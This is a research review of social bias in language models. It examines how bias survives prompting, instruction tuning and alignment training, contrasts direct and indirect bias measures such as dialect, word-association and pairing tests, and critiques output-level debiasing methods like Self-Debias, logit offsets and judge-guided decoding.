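Many users adapt a model by writing a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested whether bias persists under this kind of adaptation. They gave four models WinoBias sentences and measured how much more often each occupation was chosen when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They did this both by comparing the probabilities of possible continuations and by asking multiple-choice questions, with or without worked examples.

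The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 across 40 occupations in every model. The correlation was also high for age (at least 0.98) but weaker for nationality (at least 0.42). The bias often became smaller. In Llama 3 70B, the average absolute difference fell from 22% to 10% when the model answered questions without examples. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of change, and would be 1 even if prompting halved the bias for every occupation. Using the same sentences and the same weights for both measurements also helps make the correlation high.

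Sivakumar and colleagues then tried prompts designed to reduce bias. Two methods that ask a model to correct itself slightly increased the bias of Llama 3 8B, from 28% to between 29% and 30%. Another, which first replaces terms with neutral placeholders, lowered that model's bias to 6% and its correlation to 0.69. In the other three models, the correlation stayed at 0.88 or above. A prompt asserting the opposite of common stereotypes made the correlation negative (−0.47). These are clear cases of masking, because the original behavior returns without the prompt.

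Instruction tuning changes the weights but seems to leave the pattern of bias largely intact. Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B between the base model and its instruction-tuned version. Average bias fell from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, which examined more than 780 checkpoints. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed roughly level. They also swapped hidden states between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They first added noise to the word that names a group, which weakens the model's preference for the stereotype, and then restored the hidden state at one position and layer from a clean run. A hidden state from the base model restored the instruction-tuned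 model's preference about as well as its own did, and vice versa. The models in the three pairs tested had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each.

### Moving debiasing weights between models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*. Their method, BiasUnlearn, trains a small set of added weights to make stereotyped sentences less likely and their opposites more likely. They trained these weights on a base model, then loaded them into its instruction-tuned version. The table shows how often each instruction-tuned model preferred the stereotyped sentence on StereoSet, a benchmark of paired sentences where 50% is ideal.

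| Model | Original | Debiased directly | With weights from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.2% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 48.4% | 50.8% |

The transferred weights worked almost as well as direct training, and scores on other language tasks barely changed. Liu and colleagues infer that bias becomes fixed in pretraining and that ordinary fine-tuning cannot alter it. The transfer suggests that both versions store the stereotypes in similar ways, but instruction tuning may change a model's weights so little that many other adjustments would transfer too.

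They also predict that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model would be essentially unbiased. Their experiment does not test this, because they added the debiasing weights after instruction tuning. To test it, they would have to debias the base model, fine-tune it on ordinary data and measure the bias again. Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that much of the bias could return.

### Fine-tuning after debiasing

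No 2026 study appears to have deliberately suppressed a social bias in a large language model and then checked whether unrelated fine-tuning brought it back. The closest work does not establish what would cause a bias to return. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of BERT models often amplifies biases in the fine-tuning data, which supports the view that models can learn a bias from new data.

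In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on harmless conversations and measured fairness on BBQ in 235 of the resulting versions. Fairness improved in some and worsened in others. Methods that add small trainable weights inside the network generally disturbed fairness less than methods that learn an artificial prompt.

They also fine-tuned 96 versions on programming exercises, and overall fairness tended to fall. Programming exercises are unlikely to teach many stereotypes about age or religion, so fine-tuning may have weakened restraints from earlier training. A simpler possible explanation is that practice solving exercises made the models more inclined to pick a definite answer, when the correct answer to many BBQ questions is that the text doesn't give enough information.

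## Indirect tests of models that answer direct questions neutrally

Retraining a model's last layer requires its weights, which the developers of most leading models don't release. Outsiders can still test such a model through its answers, but direct questions reveal little once developers have trained it to answer them neutrally. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time on BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer. But when they had it match two job candidates to two posts, it tended to recommend the Black candidate as secretary and the White one as executive.

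Indirect tests like this one measure bias with questions that only imply the group or seem to be about something else. Researchers call a skew on these tests implicit bias. They call it explicit bias when a model agrees with a stereotype it is asked about directly. For a language model, "implicit" describes how the bias is measured, not a state of mind.

Most of these studies concern alignment training, which trains a model to give responses that people prefer, such as refusals of offensive requests. Like label smoothing and confidence penalties, alignment training changes the weights through a loss on the model's outputs. But it rewards particular responses instead of flattening all probabilities, so the results apply to the output-level methods only by analogy.

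### Judging speakers by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for racial bias without mentioning race. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", with versions in standard American English ("I am so happy when…"). They also used a second set of tweets in the two dialects with unrelated content. They put each text into a prompt like "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

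The adjectives came from surveys of American stereotypes that began in 1933. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 most strongly associated with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the top adjectives were all positive, but the top adjectives for speakers of the dialect were all negative.

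Dialect also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models favored conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they favored the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Each percentage is the share of cases in which that verdict was the more probable of two, so temperature scaling would not change it.

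Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors, and found that a general dislike of nonstandard writing does not explain the stereotypes well.

To see what alignment training does, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback. The table shows how favorable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

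| How the prompt indicated the group | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Named African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The direct answers improved by 0.83. The indirect ones improved by 0.12, which could be due to chance. With only nine prompts, the true indirect improvement could be as large as about 0.55, still less than the direct one. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of human feedback, because GPT-3.5 also had newer training data.

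### Word associations and paired decisions

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so they gave it a list of words such as "wedding", "office" and "salary" and told it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{Julia},\text{family})}{N(\text{Julia})} + \frac{N(\text{Ben},\text{career})}{N(\text{Ben})} - 1$$

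where $N(\text{Julia})$ is the number of words the model paired with Julia and $N(\text{Julia},\text{family})$ is the number of those that concern family. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one test with school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. Its score was therefore 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another test it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

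The study tested eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21. Larger models tended to score higher for bias.

A second test replaced each word association with a related decision. For example, a model first wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The decisions were also skewed for 19 stereotypes, but less strongly than the word associations. The models refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word-association prompts, so the word-association prompts seem not to have triggered the models' safety training at all.

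GPT-4 was much more biased when comparing two people than when Bai and colleagues described only one person and asked for a yes or no. In the one-person version, for example, it approved science for 91% of female students and humanities for all of them.

A forced choice can make a slight preference look overwhelming. A model that always writes the more likely name will write "Ben" every time, even if it gives "Ben" a probability of only 55%. Bringing the probabilities closer together would not lower its bias score unless it sampled at random. Bai and colleagues briefly checked one of their analyses and found the same results for GPT-4 whether sampling was deterministic or random.

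They also compared word associations with hidden states in Llama 3 8B. The two measures of bias agreed in aggregate but not prompt by prompt. The agreement was closest in the middle layers, which fits the other evidence that such associations form well before the output.

### Direct and indirect scores during alignment training

Does alignment training reduce both kinds of bias, or only the kind that appears in direct answers? Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, measured both with nearly the same sentences. In the indirect test, a model filled the two blanks in a sentence like "___ is nurse as ___ is engineer" from a shuffled list of ten names, five from each group. In the direct test, it rated its agreement with the completed stereotype, with "women" and "men" in the blanks. (Pandey and Chhetri made a similar comparison for stereotypes in Nepal.)

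The table shows two of the six stereotypes, with 200 tests of each kind per stereotype. "Chosen" is how often the model filled both blanks as the stereotype predicts. "Agreed" is how often it endorsed the stereotype.

| Model | Gender and occupation: chosen | Agreed | Race and good or bad: chosen | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 38% | 45% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 55% | 32% | 1% |
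| Llama 3.1 405B | 89% | 53% | 46% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 26% | 37% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95% | 20% | 27% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73% | 0% | 29% | 0% |

The two scores have different neutral points, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. A model that rejects every stereotype scores 0% on agreement. On the indirect test, a model that picked two of the ten names at random would match the stereotype 28% of the time, and one that always picked one name from each group in random order would match it 50% of the time. The race results are all below 50%, so they are not clear evidence of bias, while the occupation results are far above 50%. Agreement about occupations is also ambiguous, since the occupations came from official statistics and a model may be endorsing a fact about the labor market.

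Zhao and colleagues then trained two small pretrained models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, on a public dataset of harmless and harmful responses. They used direct preference optimization, a common form of alignment training, whose loss for each pair of responses is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p(y_l)} - \log\frac{p_0(y_w)}{p_0(y_l)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

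Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $p$ the probability under the model being trained, $p_0$ the probability before training, and $\beta$ a constant set to 0.1. The loss depends only on output probabilities, but it widens the log-odds gap between good and bad responses instead of narrowing it.

They tested the models every 100 training steps and stopped when either explicit or implicit bias had almost disappeared. In both models, explicit bias fell to nearly zero while implicit bias barely changed. This is the clearest example in the literature of an output-level loss changing direct answers but not indirect ones. However, an unchanged implicit bias score means little if it was near chance from the start. Zhao and colleagues found that implicit bias increased with model size, so it may have been low in models this small.

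Alignment training isn't the only influence on explicit bias. The largest pretrained Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, endorsed stereotypes in 3% of direct tests and chose them in 72% of indirect tests. Its instruction-tuned version endorsed them in 21% of direct tests, averaged over the six stereotypes, and chose them in 68% of indirect tests. Further training apparently made this model's direct answers more stereotyped.

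### When a model stops representing race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism inside Llama 3. They wrote 9,232 direct and indirect prompts about weapons, guilt and unpleasantness. In the indirect prompts, they told the model to assign "black" and "white" to a pair of words such as "walkman" and "grenade". In the direct prompts, they asked whether it agreed that black was more related to one word and white to the other.

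| Llama 3 70B | Agreed with the stereotype | Paired "black" with the negative word |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| After alignment | 8.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated agreement with the stereotype but made stereotyped pairings much more common. Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was processing "black" and "white" as colors, so nothing triggered the caution it had learned about race. In support of this, telling the model to treat the words purely as colors barely changed the rate of stereotyped pairings, at 93.6%, while replacing the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake lowered it to 38.5%.

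To test the idea on hidden states, they turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the hidden state for "black" or "white" from an indirect prompt and inserted it into a second prompt, which asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or color. They then measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

$$r = \Delta P(\text{color}) - \Delta P(\text{race})$$

A positive $r$ means that the inserted state pushed the answer toward color. The table gives averages over all the layers from which hidden states were taken.

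| Words in the indirect prompt | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same, described as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words behaved just like color words. Before alignment, their scores were near zero, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a sign that the base model represented both meanings. But the base model's score was near zero even for names, which have nothing to do with color. It may have been bad at answering the multiple-choice question, in which case the measure reveals little about its hidden states.

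They also had the models describe their own hidden states in words. The aligned model produced 74% fewer race-related descriptions than the base model on indirect prompts, and still produced 60% fewer on direct prompts, where race was more obviously the subject. Part of the drop could therefore reflect a general reluctance to write about race.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues recorded the hidden states for "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them into the indirect prompts. In the aligned 8B model, stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Substitutions in the early layers reduced stereotyped pairings the most, and those after layer 18 had little or no effect.

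Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that discuss black and white as races lowered the figure further, to 42.4%. Changing only the first 20 layers had about the same effect (42.3%), while changing only the last 12 brought it to 58.7%. The examples also taught the model to write about discrimination, so the improvement may not come entirely from a better representation of race. The late-layer version failed to give a definite answer in 17.4% of responses, compared with 3.7% for the early-layer version.

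The 8B model is an imperfect stand-in for the 70B one. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with 61.1% of the direct stereotypes, so it did not give the neutral answers to direct questions that the experiment was meant to explain.

### A neutral surface over a changed model

After alignment, stereotyped pairings in Llama 3 70B rose from about 64% to 91%. If alignment had only masked the original bias, the rate should have stayed near 64%. One possible reason for the rise is that alignment made the model follow the instructions more consistently, so an existing association determined more of its answers. Sun and colleagues instead propose that alignment changed how early layers represent the words. Under either explanation, training on outputs did more than mask the existing bias.

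This makes probes harder to interpret. A model can still link a group with a trait when its representation of the group weakens, so a researcher who finds less information about race in the aligned model could wrongly conclude that the bias was removed. Here, the model's answers were more stereotyped when its representation of race was weaker, and restoring that representation made them less stereotyped. Some debiasing methods erase race from the hidden states, which could make such a model's answers more stereotyped.

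The pairings may not show racial bias. Black is a common color for guns, and English has long used "black" for bad things and "white" for good ones. When names clearly indicated race, the aligned 70B model paired the Black person with the negative word less than half the time. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. Under a narrower definition, their experiment shows a strong color association but no bias against Black people.

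The dialect experiments do not have this problem, because African American English has no second meaning as a color. In these experiments, human feedback did not reduce bias or clearly increase it.

### Reasoning text is another surface

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might reveal bias behind a neutral answer. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared bias in the reasoning with bias in the answers for five small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models answered BBQ questions and explained their steps, and a larger model, Llama 3 70B, labeled each explanation as biased or unbiased. The correlation between biased explanations and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and every type of bias. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56.

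These figures probably understate the connection. Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including answers that went against the stereotype. Also, two yes-or-no labels can't have a correlation of 1 when one is more common than the other. If 10% of explanations were biased and 30% of answers were wrong, the correlation would be only 0.51 even if every biased explanation led to a wrong answer.

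When Rajwal and colleagues added a model's own unbiased reasoning to its prompt, its answers generally improved, and biased reasoning made them worse. Asking for reasoning helped some models and harmed others. Neutral reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the answer is neutral, and much weaker evidence about the model's hidden states.

A replication of the word-association test with newer models also had mixed results. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study, running each 50 times, with and without reasoning. The scores use the same scale, from −1 to 1.

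| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

All four models were clearly biased without reasoning. Reasoning cut the bias score by more than two-thirds for Claude, made no significant difference for Gemini and had no effect on Llama. The OpenAI comparison is between two separate models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of any difference between them.

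The Claude result is the most informative because Apsel and Jones tested the same model with reasoning on and off. The association returns when a user turns reasoning off, so reasoning only masks it, as prompts that reduce bias do.

Reasoning did not weaken word associations in general. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no significant change in any model. They suggest that reasoning brings in values the models learned during alignment. The models may also have recognized a well-known psychological test and balanced their answers accordingly. Analyzing the reasoning texts might settle the matter, but Apsel and Jones left that to future work.

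Another replication, *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), extended the test to transgender people. It covered seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

### Do word-association prompts measure anything that matters?

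People rarely ask a chatbot to write "Julia" or "Ben" after a list of words, so Bai and colleagues checked whether the associations this task measures predict decisions. In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the model discriminated half the time at a score of 0, it would discriminate 73% of the time at a score of 1.

However, GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, with the word list first. By the time it chose who should lead the management workshop, its context already contained "management – Ben". The decision may have followed from that text rather than from an association that would have affected it without the list. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions they tested closely mirror the word lists and so may not represent real use.

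The task also has no right answer. When a model is given two names and a mixture of family and career words, the stereotype is the most obvious way to sort the words, and a person who rejected the stereotype might sort them the same way. A high score shows that a model has learned the stereotype and uses it when nothing else guides the choice, but not what the model would do with two résumés full of relevant information. Psychologists disagree about how well implicit tests predict behavior even in people.

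In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica Hullman (2024) finds the results unsurprising for a different reason. Language models learn an enormous number of correlations from text, and fine-tuning changes their responses only to inputs like those in the fine-tuning data. Someone who looks beyond those inputs will always find prompts that bring a stereotype back. Removing the unwanted correlations everywhere would also risk damaging harmless or useful ones, including knowledge of stereotypes and history. Hullman proposes judging a test by how often its task occurs in practice and comparing the model with the alternatives, such as human recruiters.

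Bai and colleagues partly agree. They treat the word-association test as a first indicator of where to look for bias, and they do not think a score of zero is necessarily desirable, because a model that ignores race could not detect racial stereotypes.

By Hullman's standard, the dialect experiments are more relevant than the word lists, because companies already use software to screen applicants' writing. The experiments could also test label smoothing or confidence penalties. Researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one with the method and one without, and have both rank the same job applications written in two dialects. If the method only flattened the probabilities, both models would rank the applications in the same order.

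## Logit corrections and the case for correcting only the output

Temperature scaling, label smoothing and confidence penalties generally don't change which words a model ranks as more likely. A developer who wants "she" to rank above "he" can change the two words' logits directly.

### Adding an offset instead of dividing by a temperature

A logit correction adds an offset $o_v$ to the logit of each chosen token $v$ before the softmax:

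$$z'_v = z_v + o_v, \qquad \text{gap}'(c) = \text{gap}(c) + o_{\text{he}} - o_{\text{she}}$$

Dividing by a temperature shrinks or widens the gap between two logits but never changes which is larger, whereas an offset to one of them can close or reverse the gap. If "he" has a logit of 4 and "she" has 2, subtracting 2 from "he" makes them equally likely. In a context where the two logits were already equal, the same offset makes "she" more likely than "he" by 88 to 12.

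The correction also changes the probabilities of other words. In the earlier example with 50,000 other tokens at a logit of −10, subtracting 2 from the logit of "he" raises the other tokens' combined probability from 3.5% to 13%. Lowering "he" by 0.57 and raising "she" by 1.43 equalizes the pronouns without this side effect.

A fixed offset does not change the link between pronouns and occupations. GPT-2's logit for "he" minus its logit for "she" was −1.98 after "The nurse said that" and +2.57 after "The man said that". Subtracting 2 from the logit for "he" changes these gaps to −3.98 and +0.57. After the nurse prompt, "she" goes from 7 to 53 times as likely as "he". After the man prompt, "he" falls from 93% to 64% of the two pronouns' combined probability. The gaps are still 4.55 apart, so weakening a stereotype takes an offset that varies with the context.

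Most of the methods below compute that offset by running the model again on a different prompt. Like temperature, all the methods leave the hidden states for a given text unchanged.

### Self-Debias, an early context-dependent correction

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, had a model reveal which words to avoid. Their method, Self-Debias, computes the next-word probabilities twice, once for the text $x$ and once for $x$ preceded by a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:". It then penalizes words that the added sentence makes more likely. In terms of logits, the offset is

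$$o_w = \lambda \min\big(0,\; p(w\mid x) - p(w\mid x_{\text{biased}})\big)$$

where $x_{\text{biased}}$ is the text with the added sentence and $\lambda$ sets the strength. In the experiments, a floor stopped the penalty from reducing a word's weight by more than a factor of 100.

Suppose an insult has a probability of 5% normally and 25% after the added sentence. At $\lambda = 10$ its offset is −2, which cuts its weight by 86%. A word that goes from 0.1% to 0.3% gets an offset of only −0.02, although its probability tripled. The penalty therefore has little effect on bias spread over many individually unlikely words.

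Schick and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. An automatic classifier checked the continuations for six attributes, including threats and profanity. The table gives the average share of continuations with each attribute and the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

| Method | Undesired continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
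| No correction | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-Debias, $\lambda = 10$ | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-Debias, $\lambda = 100$ | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| List of 403 banned words | 27.2% | – |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 32.8% | 18.8 |

Banning a word amounts to giving it an offset of minus infinity. Banning words worked about as well as the mild version of Self-Debias but also blocked harmless uses of them. Human judges confirmed the trend for the strong version of Self-Debias, finding undesired attributes in 12.7% of continuations on average, compared with 25.2% without the correction. They also rated the corrected text slightly more fluent.

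The results for stereotypes were weaker. On CrowS-Pairs, at $\lambda = 50$, RoBERTa's preference for the more stereotyped sentence fell from 65.5% to 58.8%, and the smaller BERT's fell from 60.5% to 56.8%. But on pairs about sexual orientation, the smaller BERT's preference rose from 67.9% to 77.4%. Schick and colleagues point out that both sentences in a pair can be prejudiced, for example when one describes gay men as untrustworthy and the other describes straight men that way.

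Self-Debias relies on the model's ability to recognize the bias, so it could not correct for threats, for example, in a model that did not recognize them. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text had a given attribute, the largest T5 model was right 87.3% of the time on average, while the smallest GPT-2 was no better than chance. Self-Debias also needs an extra run of the model for each attribute, so correcting for six attributes takes seven runs per word.

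Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues (2023), in *FineDeb*, later compared Self-Debias with other methods on SEAT, which tests associations in a model's internal vectors. They note that Self-Debias does not modify those vectors, so it has the same score as BERT, 0.62 for gender. On CrowS-Pairs, which uses output probabilities, they report that Self-Debias lowers BERT's gender score from 57.3% to 52.3%. Self-Debias masks bias by design, so SEAT cannot detect any improvement it makes, and a better CrowS-Pairs score is not evidence that the hidden states have changed.

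### Subtracting the effect of a prompt

Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, applied logit corrections to two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The corrections target bias triggered by the prompt, such as a leading passage before a neutral question. The simpler method, called Static, runs the model with and without the passage and subtracts a multiple $\gamma$ of the difference:

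$$z' = z_{\text{with}} - \gamma\,(z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}})$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the corrected logits equal those without the passage, and higher values overshoot them. If the he/she gap is 2 with the passage and 0.5 without it, the corrected gap is 0.5 at $\gamma = 1$ and −1 at $\gamma = 2$. To keep the text fluent, the sampler chooses only among the 20 tokens that were most likely before the correction.

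A second method, Dynamic, concentrates the correction on words related to the passage. It multiplies each token's correction by the cosine similarity between that token's vector and the average hidden state of the passage at one layer. A token with a similarity of 0.2 gets the same correction at $\gamma = 5$ as it would under Static at $\gamma = 1$, and an unrelated token keeps its original logit.

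To see where the bias arises, Xia used the logit lens. This technique applies the readout layer to the hidden state of an earlier layer, to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In its simplest form,

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $W$ is the readout matrix. The measured divergence peaked at layers 15 to 20 in Llama and 12 to 15 in Qwen. Xia concludes that bias solidifies in these layers and that the final logits are a safer place to intervene, because the model has by then finished its reasoning.

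The logit lens shows information only if it is in a form the readout can use. An association could exist in another form at much earlier layers, as Trinley and colleagues' results at layer 8 of the same Llama model suggest. The Dynamic method also searches for its layer only from layer 15 onward, which excludes most of the range where Xia found Qwen's peak.

Xia's other reason for preferring the last layer is that changing a hidden layer ruined the output. For comparison, Xia computed a fixed vector from 500 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped prompts and added it to the hidden states at layer 16. At every strength tested, 97% of the answers were unusable. This is evidence against only one kind of edit at one layer. Xiao and colleagues adjusted nine layers of an older Llama model and still got usable answers, though with some loss of accuracy.

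The table shows Llama's answers on a multiple-choice version of StereoSet.

| Condition | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 61.5% | 36.5% | 1.7% |
| Without the passage | 18.5% | 77.3% | 4.2% |
| Static, $\gamma = 1$ | 31.7% | 58.3% | 9.6% |
| Static, $\gamma = 1.5$ | 20.1% | 63.3% | 15.1% |
| Dynamic, $\gamma = 5$ | 23.4% | 68.4% | 7.6% |

Dynamic cut stereotyped answers by 62% in Llama and 69% in Qwen. Xia reports reductions of 62% to 70% on all datasets, but the published scores fell by only about a quarter on Winogender, a test of pronouns (from 68.1 to 51.7), and on BBQ (from 72.4 to 55.6). The formula implies that Static with $\gamma = 1$ should reproduce the answers given without the passage, but the stereotyped share was 13 points higher. Limiting the choice to 20 tokens seems unlikely to explain so large a difference when there are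 only three possible answers.

Whether the correction made Llama fairer depends on the definition of fairness. Xia treats the anti-stereotyped answer as the fair one. The usual ideal on StereoSet is an even split between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, and by that standard Llama went from favoring stereotyped answers by 25 points to favoring anti-stereotyped ones by 45.

Both methods run the model twice per word and require someone to identify a passage that can safely be ignored. If the passage says that a patient is a man, subtracting its effect removes a fact about the patient.

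### Using a second model to choose the words

Logit corrections need access to the logits, which many commercial services restrict. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) avoids this requirement by replacing words instead of adjusting their probabilities. A process reward model scores each step of another model's output. Here each step is a word, which GPT-4o-mini rates for fairness and fluency on a scale from 0 to 1.

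Raheem compared three ways of using the judge:

- Best-of-N has the judge pick from several candidate words.
- Sequential has the judge explain what is wrong with a word, and the generating model then revises it.
- Constitutional has the generating model check its own word against eight written principles.

The main test had 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences with a missing word, covering eight kinds of bias. The table gives the average fairness scores for the English sentences, with 1 being the best score.

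| Model | No correction | Best-of-N | Sequential | Constitutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Best-of-N failed on the three small models because their candidates were nearly identical. An offset big enough to promote an unlikely word would avoid this problem but risk promoting nonsense.

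In a free-writing test with ten prompts and 20 words each, the Sequential and Constitutional methods raised GPT-4o-mini's fairness score from 0.46 to about 0.65. The small models' text became much worse, and Llama's fluency score fell as low as 0.14 with Best-of-N.

Sequential used the fewest model calls in the free-writing test with GPT-4o-mini. Each word took an average of 1.08 calls to the generating model and 1.15 to the judge, compared with a single call for ordinary generation. Raheem also tried first asking the generating model whether a word could be biased, so that the judge could skip harmless words. For Sequential, this raised the total from 2.23 to 2.72 calls per word. Gemma flagged 95% of words as possibly biased, so the judge could skip very few.

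The high scores are weak evidence of fairness because GPT-4o-mini both guides the revisions and grades the results. Sequential keeps a revision only if the judge's combined score for fairness and fluency goes up, so the text is almost guaranteed to improve by the judge's standards. The judge rated a story about a lead surgeon 0.30 when it continued with "him" and 1.00 when it continued with "her". A system that made every surgeon a woman could therefore get perfect scores on every story. Raheem used no human raters and warns of "performative fairness", where the text looks fair but the model's associations are unchanged.

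### Arguments for correcting only the output

Most people encounter a language model only through its output. If a writing assistant never suggests a stereotyped pronoun, its users may have no reason to care whether the hidden states link nurses with women. Saravanan and colleagues similarly argue that StereoSet reflects real harm better than SEAT, because discrimination comes from what a model produces and not just from its representations.

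Output corrections are also easy to undo, whereas changes inside the model can have side effects. In their benchmark BiasFreeBench, Xu and colleagues tested Task Vector, a weight-editing method that trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. In Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 85% to 63%. Accuracy on COPA, a test of choosing the more plausible of two causes or effects, fell from 94% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning on unbiased answers did not cause comparable losses, so the problem is this kind of edit rather than changing weights in general.

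A third argument is that measurements of bias inside a model often fail to predict how an application will behave. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with word2vec and fastText, two older kinds of word vectors. They made the vectors more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by moving the vectors directly. They then trained a new application on each version, keeping the vectors frozen. For each application, they compared two numbers:

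- WEAT, the internal score, measures whether male words lie closer than female words to words for things like careers.
- The application score is the difference in precision or recall between groups, for example between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

WEAT did not consistently predict bias in use. In English coreference, the two had a moderate positive correlation when the model used word2vec but not when it used fastText. In English hate-speech detection, WEAT's correlation with recall was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they changed the training text. In Spanish, they found no overall positive correlation for bias against women or migrants.

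Part of the mismatch came from measuring different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words from the application tests to compute the internal scores. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference but still close to zero for hate speech. Conversely, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that, in a later model, an internal measure that Orgad and colleagues had found informative explained only 2.5% of the variation in application bias when it was computed on a different dataset from the task.

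These results are a good reason to test applications directly, but they don't show that hidden associations are harmless. A score's failure to predict bias in one application doesn't tell us whether those associations will matter in another. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of measurements that depend on context, and output scores depend on context too.

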